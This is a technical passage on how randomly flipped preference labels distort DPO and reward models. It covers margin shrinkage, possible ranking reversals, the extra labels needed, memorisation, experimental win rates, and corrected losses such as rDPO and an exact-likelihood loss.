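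### How far a lower β can compensate

The policy depends on the learned reward divided by β, so a developer could make up for smaller rewards by lowering β. In the example above, lowering β from 1 to 0.40 makes the learned gaps of 0.79 produce exactly the clean policy.

That works because the rewards are evenly spaced. If the middle response has a true reward of 3 instead of 2, the true gaps are 1 and 3, and 20% flips turn them into 0.45 and 1.06. Restoring the first gap takes a β of 0.45 and the second a β of 0.35, so no single β restores both.

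The same conflict arises between prompts, since one β normally applies to all of them. For example, two prompts might each have two responses, with a true margin of 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. At 20% flips, matching the policy from clean training requires a β of 0.57 for the first prompt and 0.33 for the second. If β is 0.57 for both, the policy favors the better response too weakly on the second prompt, giving the worse one 9% of the time instead of 1.8%. If β is 0.33 for both, it favors the better response too strongly on the first prompt, giving it 85% of the time instead of 73%.

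Wang and colleagues give the exact formula for getting the true margin back from the learned one. With a = ε/(1 − ε), it is

Δ = log[(exp(Δ̃) − a) / (1 − a · exp(Δ̃))].

The shrinkage follows a curve, so changing β can't fully undo it, because β multiplies every margin by the same number. Some modified training losses account for the curve, but they require a value for the flip rate ε. Lowering β doesn't require one, and developers who tune β on held-out win rates may already be correcting for part of the shrinkage without knowing it.

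### Why flipped labels fit no Bradley–Terry reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, margins add up. If A is 2 points above B and B is 2 points above C, then A is 4 points above C. Random flips shrink the margins so that they no longer add up, as the three-response example showed. The curve from true to learned margins flattens as margins grow, so the learned margin between A and C is always less than the sum of the learned margins between A and B and between B and C. This holds for any three responses with different rewards and any flip rate between zero and one half.

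*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a Bradley–Terry reward fits the data. For each pair, the odds are the number of times the first response beats the second divided by the number of times the second beats the first. A Bradley–Terry reward fits if and only if each response can be given a positive score such that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two scores. In the example, the odds are 2.68 for the best response against the middle one and 2.68 for the middle against the worst, so the scores would require odds of 7.2 for the best against the worst. The recorded odds are 3.74, so no Bradley–Terry reward fits.

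The same paper describes a way to collect data that is sure to pass the test. The developer draws every chosen response from a "good" generator and every rejected one, independently, from a "bad" generator. Random flips break this guarantee too, because swapping the labels on a fixed share of those pairs changes the odds in exactly the way described above.

Twenty percent random flips produce the same data as a population in which 80% of annotators have reward r and 20% have the opposite reward, −r. Without knowing who gave each label, we therefore can't tell careless annotators from a minority who want the reverse of everything. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley–Terry annotators need not fit any single Bradley–Terry reward.

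The true reward still fits the flipped labels if the fitting rule accounts for flips. If the probability of preferring a response is modeled as ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(Δ) rather than σ(Δ), the original rewards of 4, 2 and 0 reproduce all three recorded shares. With unlimited labels and a known ε, flips therefore destroy no information about the reward. The distortion comes from fitting the flipped labels with σ(Δ) alone.

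When no reward fits every pair, the result depends on which pairs annotators see. Pukdee and colleagues show that training minimises the average gap between recorded and predicted preferences, measured as a KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair comes up. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove the equivalent result for DPO. In the three-response example, the weights make no difference with clean labels, because one reward fits every pair, but they do with 20% flips. If annotators compare only neighbouring responses, the best response's reward is 1.97 above the worst's, and the policy gives the best response 66% of the probability. If nearly all comparisons are between the best and the worst, the difference in reward is 1.32. The middle response's reward is then halfway between the other two, because its comparisons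 with them are symmetric, and the best response gets 56% of the probability.

### Can random flips reverse an ordering?

Under one common way of collecting data, random flips can't change how DPO ranks responses, provided every label has the same chance, below one half, of being flipped. In this setup, both responses in each pair come from the same distribution, as when a developer samples twice from one model. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO with unlimited data of this kind ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability of beating a randomly drawn rival.

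At the optimum, the fitted reward predicts an average win probability for each response that equals its recorded average win rate, or Borda count. Every response faces the same mix of rivals, so a higher recorded count requires a higher fitted reward. Uniform flips change a Borda count of b into ε + (1 − 2ε) · b, which moves all the counts closer to one half without changing their order. The true Borda counts are in the same order as the true rewards. As *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out, this holds for any rule under which a larger margin always means a higher probability of winning.

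When people really disagree, though, DPO's ranking can depend on how often each response is sampled. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups have different favourites among three responses. DPO reverses its ranking of the first two when the third response's share of the samples rises from 2% to 4%.

Uniform flips can reverse an ordering if the pairs are less evenly chosen. Suppose four responses have true rewards A = 4, B = 3, D = 1.5 and C = 0, and annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. At 20% flips, the results are:

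| Comparison | True margin | Recorded share for the better response | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 4 | 78.9% | 1.32 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 69.1% | 0.80 |
| D over C | 1.5 | 69.1% | 0.80 |

These comparisons form a chain with no loops, so the learned rewards match every shrunken margin exactly. If C's reward is set to 0, D gets 0.80, A gets 1.32 and B gets 1.61. B therefore ranks above A, although A's true reward is a full point higher.

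A's reward depends on one large gap, which the ceiling cuts from 4 to 1.32, while B's is the sum of two moderate gaps that each keep more than half their size. With a uniform reference policy and β at 1, training on clean labels gives A 68% of the probability and B 25%. Training on the flipped labels gives A 31% and B 42%. Lowering β makes this worse by moving even more probability to B.

In this example, B overtakes A at any flip rate above about 5.6%, so the rate doesn't have to be as high as 20%. That threshold is near the low end of the range that seems plausible for Anthropic's dataset. An ordinary accuracy check would miss the error, because the learned reward ranks the better response higher in all three kinds of pair that annotators saw and would score perfectly on held-out pairs of the same kinds.

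Even so, the example is fragile. If annotators also compared A with B directly, just one-seventh as often as each of the other pairs, A would rank first again. The example also requires several linked comparisons on one prompt, but many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt.

In such datasets, the model links responses by generalising from one prompt to another. Suppose a reward model adds up points for features of a response: 4 for refusing a dangerous request, 1.5 for clear prose and 1.5 for good organisation, and the two responses in each training pair differ in only one of these features. As before, 20% flips reduce the learned value of refusing to 1.32 points, while clear prose and good organisation are worth 1.61 together. The learned reward would therefore prefer a polished dangerous answer to a clumsy refusal, even though it ranks every training pair correctly.

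Real pairs usually differ in several features at once, and a pair that sets safety against style provides the same kind of information as a direct comparison of A and B. So the example doesn't suggest that random flips often reverse rankings in practice. But it does show that we can't safely assume random errors cancel out, particularly for large differences that are rarely compared with small ones in the data.

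Gopalan and colleagues construct a similar reversal without any flips. Their three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and their policy has one adjustable number, which can make the second-best response more likely only by making the best less likely. When comparisons between the second-best and the worst response dominate the data, DPO makes the second-best more likely than the best. By my calculation, this happens once those comparisons are about 3.7 times as frequent as those for each of the other two pairs.

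That reversal happens because the policy is too simple to represent the true reward. In the four-response example, the policy can represent any reward, and the flips cause the reversal. Both reversals require an unbalanced set of comparisons. A language model trained on real labels could be affected by both causes at once.

### When flips act as a brake

The analysis so far has assumed that the Bradley–Terry model is true, so clean labels have always led to the right policy. Flips are less clearly harmful when true preferences are certain, meaning that every careful annotator would pick the same response. Every clean label then favours that response, and the best-fitting margin is infinite.

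Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best policy then never gives the other response, whatever the value of β, so the penalty that should keep the policy near the reference policy stops working.

Small samples cause the same problem when true preferences are not certain. If annotators favour a response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it about half the time. With one label per pair, which is common, the recorded preference is 100% one way or the other. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this than DPO because reward models in practice stop well short of the infinite margins that would fit such labels best, and DPO lacks that protection.

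When the true preference is certain, random flips keep the learned margin finite. The margin equals the ceiling, log((1 − ε)/ε), so β matters again. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this by training on a single pair whose true preference is certain. For both an ordinary reward model and DPO, the fitted probability of preferring the better response settles at 0.8 when the flip rate is 20% and at 0.6 when it is 40%. They treat this as bias because the true probability in their set-up is 1, but the same effect also protects against runaway margins.

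Developers sometimes create this effect on purpose with label smoothing. The smoothed DPO loss, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call conservative DPO, counts each label as mostly right and slightly wrong:

−(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · log σ(−Δ).

Flipping a share ε of clean labels at random produces, on average, the same loss as deliberate label smoothing.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) provides some experimental support for the idea that near-random labels make DPO less confident. It compares models trained on pairs of translations. A model trained only on clear preferences often gave one side of a held-out tied pair a probability above 0.8. Adding tied pairs to the training data made the model's preferences less extreme on both clear and tied pairs. These were real ties, for which a probability near one half is correct, so the result doesn't show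 that reversing clear labels helps.

A finite reward gap can still produce an extreme policy. At 20% flips, the ceiling on the gap corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. With β at 1, the policy gives the better response 80% of the time, and with β at 0.5 it does so 94% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the ceiling barely restrains the policy. With β at 1, the ceiling can restrain it too much. If everyone would rank three responses the same way and annotators compare all pairs equally often, 20% flips leave 9% of the probability on the response ranked last.

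Flips and smoothing also differ when each pair has only one label and the model is large enough to memorise it. Smoothing at 20% gives every pair a target margin of 1.39 in the recorded direction. Flipping 20% of labels lets every margin grow without limit, in the wrong direction for the flipped pairs. Flips limit margins only when the model averages over many similar pairs, and a developer can get that effect from smoothing without reversing any labels.

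## How much do flips cost in practice?

Real preference datasets are finite, and most have only one label per pair. In such data, flips shrink the learned margins, make it harder to estimate which response is better, and can lead a large model to memorise individual wrong labels.

### The cost in extra labels

Suppose a share p of annotators truly prefer response A to response B. Flips at rate ε shrink A's recorded lead over an even split from p − ½ to (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). For a close pair, the random error in the share recorded from n labels is about 1/(2√n) with or without flips. To detect the smaller lead as reliably, the developer has to shrink this error by the same factor of 1 − 2ε, which takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

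Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a similar result for a whole policy. Their main case is a log-linear policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of d fixed features, much like a language model in which only the last layer is trained. With n pairs, the distance between the learned weights and the best ones is, with high probability, at most of the order

1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the policy can produce. A second theorem shows that the loss in average reward is at most proportional to this distance. To keep that loss below s, it is therefore enough to have about

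n = κd / (s²γ²β²(1 − 2ε)²)

pairs, where κ is smaller when the original model's responses cover the features well. Compared with clean data, the number of pairs grows by a factor of 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. By this rule, 60,000 pairs with 20% flips are worth about 21,600 clean pairs, and with 40% flips they are worth 2,400.

This result holds for a loss that corrects for a known ε, not for plain DPO. It also assumes that every feature varies in the original model's responses, because labels can't reveal the weight of a feature that never varies. For neural networks whose features change during training, the bound on the weights has an extra term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

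The formula gives an upper bound, so the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² compares one worst case with another. For a single margin, the exact cost is easy to calculate from the Fisher information, which determines how precise the best possible estimate can be. If p̃ is the recorded share of wins, flips multiply the number of labels needed by

p̃(1 − p̃) / [(1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p)].

| Flip rate | True margin 0 | True margin 1 | True margin 3 |
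|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 7.7 times | 30 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 32 times | 134 times |

The factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² is exact for tied responses but too low for clear preferences. A response with a true margin of 3 loses about 5% of its comparisons, and the size of the margin has to be estimated from those rare losses. When 20% of labels are flipped, the response appears to lose 23% of its comparisons, and most of those losses are flips.

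A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* fits the theory well. Its reward is linear, so the true preference is a direction in feature space. Averaged over flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the angle between the learned and true directions was 0.383 with plain DPO and 0.150 when the method had the correct labels. The first angle is 2.6 times the second, which matches the average of 1/(1 − 2ε) over those four rates.

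### How a model memorises flipped labels

DPO scales each update by σ(−Δ), where Δ is the policy's implicit reward margin for the response labeled better, so labels that contradict the policy's ranking get the most weight. If the policy already favors the better response by a margin of 3, a correct label gets a weight of 0.05 and a flipped label gets 0.95, about twenty times as much. At this margin, if 20% of labels are flipped, they contribute 83% of the total weight.

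Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROPO* that DPO's weighting can amplify noise. When a partly trained model disagrees with a label, the disagreement is some evidence that the label is wrong, but DPO gives that label more weight.

If the model has to treat similar pairs alike, the opposing pulls from correct and flipped labels cancel at the maximum margin derived earlier, which is 1.39 when 20% of labels are flipped. But a large model can memorise the flips by giving each pair its own large margin in favour of the response labelled as preferred.

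The training loss can reveal this. If 10% of labels were flips and a model learned only which response is usually better, its average loss could not fall below 0.33. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) trained the chat model Zephyr-7B with DPO on 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. With human labels, the loss was 0.283 after a quarter of the training and 0.031 at the end. A margin of about 3.5 in favour of the recorded label on every pair would give a loss of 0.031, so the model must have memorised almost all the labels, including any wrong ones. This did no visible harm, as the model's MT-Bench score was 6.74 out of 10 halfway through training and 6.72 at the end.

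It is less clear when in training a model memorises flips. Neural networks typically learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later, but *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic problems fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones early in training. This happened with three optimisers, and a similar pattern appeared on images of handwritten digits. The suggested cause is that wrong labels can produce a larger update per example, as they do in DPO. However, these networks processed the whole dataset at every step, whereas language models train on small batches.

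*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) follows 2,000 preference pairs through the first pass over the data, with 20% random flips. Its training method gives less weight to pairs whose preference seems fragile. The weights of flipped and clean pairs gradually moved apart, and by the end of the pass flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight on average than clean ones. Even in the lowest-weighted fifth of the data, most pairs were clean. One pass therefore separated the two groups only weakly, although plain DPO might behave differently.

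Longer training can worsen the damage from flipped labels. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on Reddit summaries and found that the losses on clean and flipped pairs moved closer together from the first epoch to the second, as would be expected if the model were memorising the labels. With the original labels, the model's win rate rose from 49.0% after one epoch to 53.6% after two. With 20% of the labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one epoch to 39.2% after three.

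A second epoch doesn't always hurt. In the language-model experiment from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, the methods that don't correct individual labels had win rates of about 30% after one epoch and averaged between 37% and 45% after two, apparently against the same baseline. That experiment trained only a small set of added weights, which may have left the model less room to memorise.

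### Does harder optimisation do more harm?

A reasonable worry about RLHF is that a policy trained harder against a noisy reward model will exploit more of its errors.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested DPO and RLHF on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average true reward was 0.88 after DPO and 0.78 after RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both methods reached 0.99 on clean labels. RLHF therefore lost about twice as much reward, but DPO's average ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 at earlier points in training, so the comparison depends on when training stops. The experiment didn't vary how hard PPO optimised, so it doesn't show whether harder optimisation does more harm.

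A simple calculation suggests that independent errors alone do not make harder optimisation lower the true reward. Suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with variance v, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors with variance s². By the formula for the best policy, optimising against the noisy rewards raises the average true reward by v/β and the average error by s²/β. Halving β doubles both. As β falls, the reward model overstates the policy's quality by more, but the true reward also keeps rising, and errors make up a constant share, s²/(v + s²), of the apparent gain.

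However, lowering β can reduce the true reward if a few bad responses get extremely high scores, because the policy moves towards those responses. It also does harm if flips have reversed the order of two good responses, as in the earlier four-response example.

### Win rates with 5% to 50% noise

Gao and colleagues measured how the win rate falls as the disagreement rate rises from 5% to 50%. They trained T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. A larger model, T5-XXL with 11 billion parameters, provided the gold reward, which they used both to produce the labels and to calculate the win rate against the model before preference training. Using one model for both removes the disagreement between labels and judge that real experiments can't avoid.

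Gao and colleagues labelled the pairs in three ways. For random noise, they reversed the correct label with a fixed probability. For stochastic noise, they used the σ(Δ/γ) rule described earlier, which puts most errors on close pairs. For Gaussian noise, they added a random error to each response's gold reward and picked the response with the higher total, which simulates an imperfect reward model. They adjusted each method to reach a target disagreement rate, trained with DPO at β = 0.5, and repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

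Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the original more than half the time at 45% noise, but less than half the time at 50%, when the labels were random.

According to the paper's abstract, a ten-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. A drop this large occurs only when the labels are already close to random, though Liang and colleagues repeat the figure as a reason to worry about noisy preferences. Most published disagreement rates for real data are below this near-random level, and the rates of plain labelling errors are lower still.

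The theory helps explain why the curve gets steeper. Every ten points of noise subtract 0.2 from the factor 1 − 2ε, so the first ten points leave 80% of the signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes the rest. The first ten points multiply the number of labels needed by about 1.6. Going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by four, and at 50% no number of labels is enough.

The result at 50% also points to memorisation. Random labels favour neither response on average, so DPO would leave the model unchanged if it had unlimited data. The model instead fitted the random labels in a limited dataset and got worse.

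Gao and colleagues also tried a higher β to keep the model closer to its starting point. This generally didn't help, and on summaries it sometimes made results worse. Flips already shrink the learned margins, and a higher β makes the policy respond less to those margins. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly lowered the win rate.

### Chance variation did as much harm as flips

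Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of noise at equal disagreement rates. The stochastic noise at γ = 1 consists only of Bradley–Terry variation, with no flips, but still produces disagreement rates of roughly 20–30%. In this experiment, that variation did about as much harm as random flips at the same rates.

Anyone who collects one human label per pair therefore can't reach the 0% point on these curves. That point requires every label to match the gold ordering, even when the two responses are almost equally good. Training annotators to avoid mistakes wouldn't be enough, because much of the disagreement would remain.

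This differs from the earlier result that Bradley–Terry variation does no harm, which assumes unlimited labels. With limited data, a label that goes against the better response by chance looks exactly like a flip. The win rate also counts only which of two responses is better, so learning the sizes of the margins does little to raise it.

A measure other than win rate might have shown a difference between the types of noise. Stochastic noise mostly affects close pairs, where learning the wrong preference means choosing a response that is nearly as good. Random flips are just as common on pairs where one response is dangerous or useless. Two policies could therefore have the same win rate while one produces far more serious failures. "No significant difference" also does not rule out small differences that 5 to 10 runs could not detect.

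### Results from larger models

Later experiments used larger models and real preference datasets. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets, flipped 20% or 40% of the labels, and had GPT-4 judge the results. They compared the summaries with the dataset's preferred summaries, and the other responses with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, and compares each model with one trained by DPO on the original labels. These are the win rates for plain DPO:

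| Source | Model and data | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | – | 86.2 | – | 82.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | – | 68.3 | – | 65.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0 | – | 56.8 | – | 49.6 |
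| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | – | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | – | 46.1 | – | 44.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8 | – | 42.4 | – | 35.2 |

Adding 20% flips lowered the win rate by 1.5 to 14.4 points, and by 4 to 9 points in five of the seven rows. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) reports a similar loss. With 20% of the labels flipped, plain DPO's result on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell by 8.7% for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained for one epoch. If that means 8.7% of the original 62.8% win rate, the drop is about 5.5 points.

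Model size doesn't explain the spread, since Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B are about the same size but Llama-2-7B lost more on two of the three datasets. Some of the differences come from how the researchers set up the comparison. For example, the 90.6% for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback is a published score for another team's model, so the drop from that score may partly reflect differences in training.

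### Injected flips add to existing noise

The column "no added flips" doesn't mean that the data had no wrong labels. Suppose a dataset already has a flip rate of ε₁ and a researcher flips each label again with probability ε₂. A label ends up wrong if exactly one of the two flips happens, because a second flip repairs the first. The total flip rate is therefore ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₂(1 − ε₁), which can be rewritten as

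1 − 2ε_total = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂).

Randomly flipping 20% of labels in data that already has 25% flipped brings the total to 35% rather than 45%, because some new flips undo old ones (1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). The added flips multiply the number of labels needed by 2.8, and the original flips had already made that number four times what clean data would require.

The formula also works if ε₁ is a disagreement rate that includes chance variation, because the researcher flips labels at random. In the earlier audit of open datasets, a reward model scored the chosen response higher in 70–80% of UltraFeedback's pairs. If that model were always right, adding 20% flips would raise the disagreement rate from 20–30% to 32–38%, and adding 40% would raise it to 44–46%. Gao and colleagues' experiments start from labels that match the gold reward perfectly, so the total noise after 20% flips differs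 between their experiments and Liang and colleagues'.

Existing noise doesn't fully explain these results, though. If the original disagreement rate was around 25%, Liang and colleagues' second increase, from 20% to 40% flips, should have moved the models onto the steep part of Gao and colleagues' curve. But in four of their six rows, the second increase lowered performance less than the first. The choice of opponent may partly explain this. Gao and colleagues compare the trained model with its own starting point, whereas a model with a strong starting point can keep beating text-davinci-003 even after losing most of its gains from preference training. The losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B do grow, with successive 10% increases in flips lowering its score by 4.1, 4.2 and 7.2 points.

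By the same arithmetic, if the labels disagree with the gold reward 25% of the time and 10% of all labels are random flips, correcting every flip would lower the disagreement rate to 19%. In that range of Gao and colleagues' curve, removing six points of noise raises the win rate by less than six points. A larger model trained for several epochs might gain more, since it can memorise more of the flips.

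### Other reasons the results differ

Drops in win rate are hard to compare when the starting rates differ. Mistral-7B's win rate on UltraFeedback fell from 90.6% to 82.7%, which nearly doubled its share of losses, from 9.4% to 17.3%. The same 7.9-point drop from 50% would have increased the share of losses by only about a sixth.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Cho and colleagues compared their method with DPO on the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, using Qwen2.5-7B. Their method won 76.9% of the time when the judge was Skywork, an open reward model, and 61.3% when it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its lead over an even split was more than twice as large with Skywork. The Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment in the table above used the same Skywork model, and its losses might look smaller with a different judge.

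The experiments also use very different values of β. Gao and colleagues set it to 0.5, Devanathan and colleagues usually set it to 0.1, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* sets it to 0.01. DPO's margin is β times the change in the log-odds of the two responses. To reach a margin of 1, the policy has to change those log-odds by 2 when β is 0.5, by 10 when it is 0.1, and by 100 when it is 0.01. With a low β, both flipped and correct labels can therefore move the policy much further before their gradients shrink. A lower β could raise or lower the win rate, and these experiments differ in too many other respects to isolate its effect.

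Datasets also differ in how close in quality the two responses in a pair are. Cho and colleagues replaced some of UltraFeedback's pairs with tied pairs, whose two responses had identical scores. As the share of tied pairs rose from 0% to 30%, their method's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. Unlike their method, DPO learns a preference from every tied pair. The growing lead doesn't show how much DPO's own performance fell, because both models in each comparison trained on the changed data. But it suggests that a dataset with many ambiguous pairs can limit DPO's performance even if none of its labels are flipped.

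### The study that found no correlation

Devanathan and colleagues concluded that data quality had no correlation with DPO's performance, which seems to contradict the other experiments. They trained Zephyr-7B on the Chatbot Arena pairs with up to 75% of the labels flipped, once with human labels and once with labels from GPT-4 Turbo. In an appendix, they repeated the test on UltraFeedback and on Stanford Human Preferences, which is built from Reddit comments. The table gives the average MT-Bench scores, compared with 6.75 before preference training.

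| Flipped labels | Chatbot Arena, human labels | Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo labels | UltraFeedback | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.72 | 6.99 | 7.23 | 6.44 |
| 5% | 6.76 | 6.96 | 6.87 | 6.45 |
| 25% | 6.73 | 7.01 | 6.69 | 6.27 |
| 50% | 6.70 | 7.08 | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| 75% | 6.58 | 6.98 | 5.93 | 5.66 |

The claim of no correlation rests on the two Chatbot Arena columns. With human labels, preference training hadn't improved the model, so flips had no gain to remove. With GPT-4 Turbo's labels, the model improved, but it improved just as much when 75% of the labels were reversed. At that rate, DPO is mostly training the model to prefer the responses that GPT-4 Turbo rejected. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to have come from the preferences, so the test could not have shown whether their quality mattered.

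The training settings may also have hidden an effect of flips. When Devanathan and colleagues tuned β on the human labels, the score without flips rose from 6.72 to 7.18, a bigger change than flips caused in either of those two columns. At the tuned setting, 5% flips lowered the score slightly, to 7.08, though they had not lowered it before tuning.

On the two larger datasets, the scores fell as the flip rate rose. The UltraFeedback result is surprisingly steep at the start. Preference training raised the score by 0.47 with the original labels, and flipping just 5% of them removed three-quarters of that gain. (The 25% row is less certain, because another table in the paper gives the same UltraFeedback and Stanford scores for 20% flips.)

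The loss of precision in the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule can't explain that drop. By that rule, 5% flips should do about as much harm as discarding a fifth of the data. Devanathan and colleagues also trained on random subsets of UltraFeedback, and the model scored 7.42 with three-quarters of the pairs and 7.38 with a quarter, both slightly higher than with the full dataset. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be chance, and on Stanford Human Preferences 5% flips made no difference. But if the UltraFeedback result holds up, a wrong label can do much more damage than a missing one, and it could make sense for a developer to discard many good pairs to remove a few bad ones.

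## Can a changed training objective cancel the flips?

A developer can change the loss instead of discarding pairs. The alternatives differ mainly in how much weight they give each label. Plain DPO gives each label a weight of σ(−Δ), where Δ is the margin in favour of the label, so labels that contradict the model get the most weight. The table compares DPO with four other losses, three of which need an assumed flip rate, here 20%. A negative weight means that training moves the model away from the label.

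| Margin in favour of the label | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | Exact likelihood | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

### Label smoothing shrinks margins a second time

In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed the smoothed loss introduced earlier, −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ), as a remedy for noisy preferences. Since −log σ(−Δ) equals −log σ(Δ) + Δ, it simplifies to

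−log σ(Δ) + εΔ.

This is the DPO loss plus a penalty of ε times the margin Δ. The weight on a label is σ(−Δ) − ε, which reaches zero when Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε). Above that value, the loss pushes the margin back down.

Label smoothing further shrinks margins that noisy labels have already made too small. Flips multiply tanh(Δ/2) by 1 − 2ε, and smoothing multiplies it by the same factor again. With 20% flips, a true margin of 2 becomes 0.99 under DPO and 0.56 with smoothing, while a true margin of 4 becomes 1.32 under DPO and 0.72 with smoothing. Smoothing can still help by limiting the margins of memorised labels.

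### A loss that is right on average

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO (rDPO) so that the effect of flips cancels on average. Write L(Δ) for the DPO loss −log σ(Δ). The rDPO loss on a recorded label is

[(1 − ε) · L(Δ) − ε · L(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why it works, let Δ be the margin in favour of the response that the annotator really preferred. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε the label is flipped, and L(Δ) and L(−Δ) trade places. The average is

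[(1 − ε)² L(Δ) − ε(1 − ε) L(−Δ) + ε(1 − ε) L(−Δ) − ε² L(Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

The two L(−Δ) terms cancel. The remaining factor, (1 − ε)² − ε², equals 1 − 2ε, so the average is L(Δ), the loss on the clean label.

The proof holds for any margins, including those from a model that can't represent the true reward. With unlimited labels and the right ε, rDPO therefore gives the same policy as DPO on clean data. In the earlier four-response example, where a 20% flip rate put B above A, rDPO would restore the correct order.

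Its weakness is easier to see in another form of the same loss:

L(Δ) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] · Δ.

Smoothing adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the margin Δ, whereas rDPO subtracts a term proportional to Δ. That term is Δ/3 at a flip rate ε of 20% and 2Δ at 40%. As Δ grows, L(Δ) approaches zero but the subtracted term keeps growing, so the rDPO loss has no lower limit. The weight rDPO gives a label is σ(−Δ) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which at a 20% flip rate never falls below 1/3, however well the model already fits the pair.

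If each pair has many labels, the bonuses rDPO gives for opposing labels limit each other. With one label per pair, a model that can fit every pair separately can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by raising the margin on every recorded label, including the flipped ones. Even ten labels per pair may not be enough. Suppose 90% of annotators truly prefer A and the flip rate is 20%. There is then about a 22% chance that at least nine of the ten recorded labels favour A. A 20% flip rate limits A's expected share to 80%, and rDPO has no finite best margin for a pair whose recorded share is higher than that.

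The stronger push moves the policy faster in the wrong direction on flipped labels and in the right direction on correct ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues see it as an advantage because correct labels are more common. The push also makes the loss on individual pairs very noisy. Their variance formula implies that the rDPO loss on a pair with margin Δ has a standard deviation of |Δ| · √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). With 40% flips and a margin of 2, the standard deviation is 4.9, while the clean loss that rDPO estimates is 0.13.

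### The exact likelihood

A more direct approach is to write down the probability of the recorded label under the flip model and maximise it. The loss is

−log[(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ)].

Wang and colleagues reached this loss by another route. They took the formula that connects the margins learned from noisy labels to the true ones and substituted it into the ordinary loss. With a = ε/(1 − ε), their result is

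−log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)].

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives the probability in the first formula, so the two losses differ only by the constant −log(1 − ε) and train the model identically. They call the loss URM (unbiased reward model) when it trains a reward model and UDPO (unbiased DPO) when it trains a policy.

The weight on a label has a simple interpretation. Let q be the probability that the label is correct, given the flip rate and the model's current margin. The weight is then

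q · σ(−Δ) − (1 − q) · σ(Δ).

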